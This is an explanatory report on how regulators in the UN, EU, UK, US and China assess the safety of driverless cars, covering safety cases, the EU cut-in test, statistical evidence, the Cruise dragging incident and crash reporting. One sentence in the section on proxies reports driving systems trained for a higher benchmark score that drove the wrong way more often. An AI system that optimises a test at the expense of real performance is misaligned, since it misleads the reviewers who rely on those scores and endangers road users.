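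UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. Its lead author was Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. The standard lists many hazards and mistakes to consider and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate. It also requires companies to keep checking, after release, whether the claims in the safety case are still true.

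Waymo's published approach is meant to show that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. According to Liu and colleagues, it groups hazards into those from the system's design, those from the car's behaviour and those that arise in service. They criticise Waymo and other companies for leaving most details of the tests out of such publications. Outsiders can therefore follow the argument but can't check the evidence.

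A company writing its own safety case also tends to look for evidence that supports its claims rather than for problems. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case, which tries to prove that the safety claim is false. A reviewer could ask a separate team to write one before approving the car.

### What the law requires

The table summarises the main rules as of December 2026.

| Authority | Status | Main evidence required |
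|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force | Audited safety case, a mix of tests, and monitoring after release |
| European Union | In force since 2022, with limits on numbers | Scenario tests, an audit of the safety argument, and monitoring after release |
| United Kingdom | Act passed in 2024, safety principles still in draft | Checks against the principles before release, then monitoring |
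| United States (federal) | No safety standard specific to automated driving | Crash reports |
| California | Permits required | Testing in stages, and crash reports |
| China | Mandatory standard published in July 2026, applies from July 2027 | Standardised test scenarios alongside other evidence |

The UN rules come in two versions with the same technical content. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in a 1958 agreement will recognise each other's approvals, while a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, has no mutual recognition. Under the 1998 agreement, each country decides whether to put the rules into its law. The 1958 version becomes binding around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of the July 30 notice (United Nations, 2026).

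According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a company must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Its evidence should come from simulation, closed tracks and real roads, and regulators will check whether its scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the rules set no numerical performance requirements.

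A competent and careful driver is a sensible standard for driverless cars, but nobody knows how often such drivers crash. Even a company with billions of driverless miles would therefore need a model of a good driver, such as Waymo's NIEON, to show that its cars meet the standard.

Britain has the same difficulty. Its Automated Vehicles Act requires safety principles that hold driverless vehicles to at least the level of careful and competent human drivers. That standard alone does not settle how to measure safety performance, and the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* asked how to do it. The government proposed ten principles in June 2026. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, lists their themes as vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. The consultation closed in September, and the government plans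 to put a final version to Parliament in 2027.

### Europe's pass marks

The EU's rules are more specific. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, includes a test in which another vehicle cuts in front of the car. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is more than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed, β is the car's maximum braking, ρ is its reaction time and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. For an ordinary car, the regulation sets these last three at 6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h (37 mph), the limit is 1.64 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

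An inspector can repeat this test and get a clear pass or fail. But the result does not show how often vehicles cut in more closely than in the test, or how many people would die when they do. So the regulation also requires companies to estimate the remaining risk. It suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which at 25 mph is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles meet this limit, a company relying on road driving alone would need 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death.

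Companies do not have to drive far enough to measure a death rate. Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, lists injury rates, collision rates and impact energy as alternative measures. It also describes three ways to estimate the remaining risk: simulating scenarios and weighting them by how often they occur, replaying whole recorded trips with the current software, and breaking a failure into several smaller ones that would have to happen together.

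The last method can save a lot of testing, but it depends on the smaller failures being independent. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. If the radar also misses 5% of the pedestrians the camera misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, they both miss the same pedestrian once in 20,000 encounters, or 50 times as often. A company would have to test the two sensors together to measure this overlap.

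The approval authority checks the company's argument through document audits, spot checks and tests it chooses. If satisfied, it treats the remaining risk as acceptable, but the company stays responsible for safety and must report problems after release.

### Permits in America and tests in China

American car makers certify their own vehicles, and Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. Federal standards have to be specific and objective. A safety case doesn't easily meet that requirement, because two competent assessors could disagree about whether it is convincing. Sidley thinks the United States is very unlikely to copy the UN text into its rules. In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over driverless vehicles and aim to replace the current mix of state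 rules with a federal framework.

California requires permits in stages, first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and finally for public deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The Department of Motor Vehicles' 2025 draft regulations proposed that cars complete at least 50,000 test miles at each testing stage. At the human rate Waymo uses, about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Engineers may find common faults in that distance, but it is far too short to show that a car is safer than a human driver.

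China's new standard, GB 44721:2026, covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists July 2027 as the start date for new vehicle types and July 2028 for all types. According to 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, the standard adds standardised test scenarios to the kinds of evidence used internationally. These scenarios make companies easier to compare, but they also give every company the same targets to train for.

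### Why reviewers rely on proxies

A reviewer who understands the limits of a proxy still has reasons to use one. A company applying for approval wants an answer within months rather than after 750 million miles of driving. Scenario tests and simulations are cheaper than driving, and a second laboratory can repeat them. The reviewer may also have to reach a yes or no from a lot of uncertain evidence, and a pass mark makes that decision easier to defend.

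Outside reviewers also have limited access to data. A company can examine every near miss in its logs, while an outsider may have only a partly redacted crash report. This is one reason Liu and colleagues want independent tests before large-scale release. Their Michigan assessment is an example, and it needs no access to a car's software.

GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often Than Human* (2026) defends a different proxy, the overall crash rate. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, argues that officials should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles rather than by a single video or incident. This guards against overreaction, but only where the cars have driven enough miles.

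The main danger of a fixed test is that companies will design for the test instead of the road. Volkswagen did this with emissions, programming diesel cars to recognise an official test and pollute less during it. Driving software can have the same problem without any intent to cheat. Zhu and colleagues found that training for a higher benchmark score made some systems drive the wrong way more often. Secret or randomly chosen scenarios reduce this risk, but they make it harder for a company to check a result it disputes.

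Numerical limits can also make the evidence look more precise than it is. Suppose a company estimates 0.8 deaths per 10 million hours by multiplying three rates, which is below the EU's suggested limit of 1. If each rate is 10% too low, the true figure is 1.1 and the car should have failed. The JRC recommends combining such estimates with qualitative arguments because the estimates are limited in scope. This is good advice, but reviewers must still decide how much weight to give a persuasive argument when the estimate is unfavorable.

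### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise had favourable crash statistics when California stopped its driverless cars. In 2023, the company reported 65% fewer collisions over its first million driverless miles than human ride-hailing drivers would have had. That August, the Public Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On October 24, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

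The department said that Cruise had first shown it video only up to the initial stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video to officials, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The firm also found that the employees had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the crash fully.

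One more crash would hardly have changed Cruise's overall crash rate. But the dragging contradicted any claim that the car behaved safely after a collision (a rebutting defeater), and it exposed a fault that every car with the same software might share. Cruise's incomplete account gave officials reason to doubt much of the other evidence (an undercutting defeater), because they depended on the company for its crash reports, mileage and test results.

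Adkins is right that one incident is poor evidence about a crash rate, but it can be strong evidence about a particular fault or about whether a company is telling the truth. California did not need proof that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers to make its decision. Cruise stopped driverless operation across the country that week, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

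### Whether to release cars before their safety is proven

Strict requirements can lead to more deaths if they keep safer cars off the road. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They modeled hundreds of possible futures, with different rates of adoption and improvement. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them, in some cases more than half a million over 30 years.

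In a simplified example, if cars that were 10% safer did all American driving, they would prevent about 3,900 of the roughly 39,000 deaths a year. Over a five-year wait for cars that were 90% safer, they would prevent nearly 20,000. Releasing these cars early might also shorten the wait, because developers would learn from more driving.

The result depends on the early cars being safer. By the RAND formula for road testing, showing a 10% reduction in deaths with 80% power would take about 51 billion miles, or 250 years at Waymo's recent pace. If the cars were instead 10% more dangerous, the same policy would cause 3,900 extra deaths a year, and detecting the increase could take just as long.

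Koopman objects that the promise of saving lives later is often used to excuse risks now, without good evidence that the cars are already safer. In his book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and later work with the legal scholar William Widen, he argues that a lower total number of deaths is not enough, because a fleet could save passengers while killing more pedestrians, who never agreed to take part. Koopman and Widen also argue that a company should answer for negligent driving in a particular crash, as a human driver would, even if its cars have a good average safety record.

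Early release could also delay better cars if it led to a scandal. In the example above, each year of delay to the 90% safer cars would lead to about 31,000 more deaths, because the 10% safer cars would be on the road instead. A delay of seven or eight months would cancel the benefit of five years of early release. Cruise's collapse shows that one crash can end a company's programme, though Waymo's continued growth suggests that such a crash need not stop the whole industry.

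Approving cars in stages is a compromise between waiting and full release. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) describes a cap of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle, which the EU has begun to lift for automated parking. If 1,500 cars drove non-stop at 25 mph, they would cover about 330 million miles a year and, at the average American death rate used by RAND, cause three or four deaths. The cap therefore contains the harm from a bad approval, but the fleet would still need more than two years without a death to show that it met the EU's suggested limit.

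Each stage is useful only if someone is prepared to stop the expansion. The reviewer and the company can agree in advance which events would stop it, such as a serious injury caused by the software or repeated failures to stop for school buses. Otherwise, the expansion may continue because the cars are already on the road and passengers rely on them.

### Reporting every company's miles and crashes

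David Harkey, president of IIHS, says the current U.S. data collection system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. One remedy would be for every company to report its mileage monthly, as Teoh and colleagues want.

Mileage reports would soon help show whether smaller companies' cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose a company's cars have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. At the human injury-crash rate Waymo uses, the company would have a better than 80% chance of showing a statistically significant reduction within about 1.7 million driverless miles.

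Teoh and colleagues also want crash reports to include whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control immediately before impact, since the automation may have been switched off seconds earlier. They also want the reports to include whether a remote operator was steering the car or only giving advice.

Other proposals would save researchers from reading every description. NHTSA could mark the most complete report on each crash and use one identification number for all the vehicles involved, including those from different companies. Companies could record damage in standard categories, such as a scratched bumper or a broken sensor, because "minor damage" can mean many things. They could also use the crash types already in NHTSA's databases of human drivers' crashes.

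Data on human drivers' crashes need to improve too. Teoh and colleagues ask states to record the latitude and longitude of every crash, so that researchers can compare robotaxis with human drivers in the same area. They want a database that researchers can download and use without months of sorting. Companies would still supply their own figures, so NHTSA would need to check a sample of the mileage against vehicle logs, and the crashes against police and insurance records.
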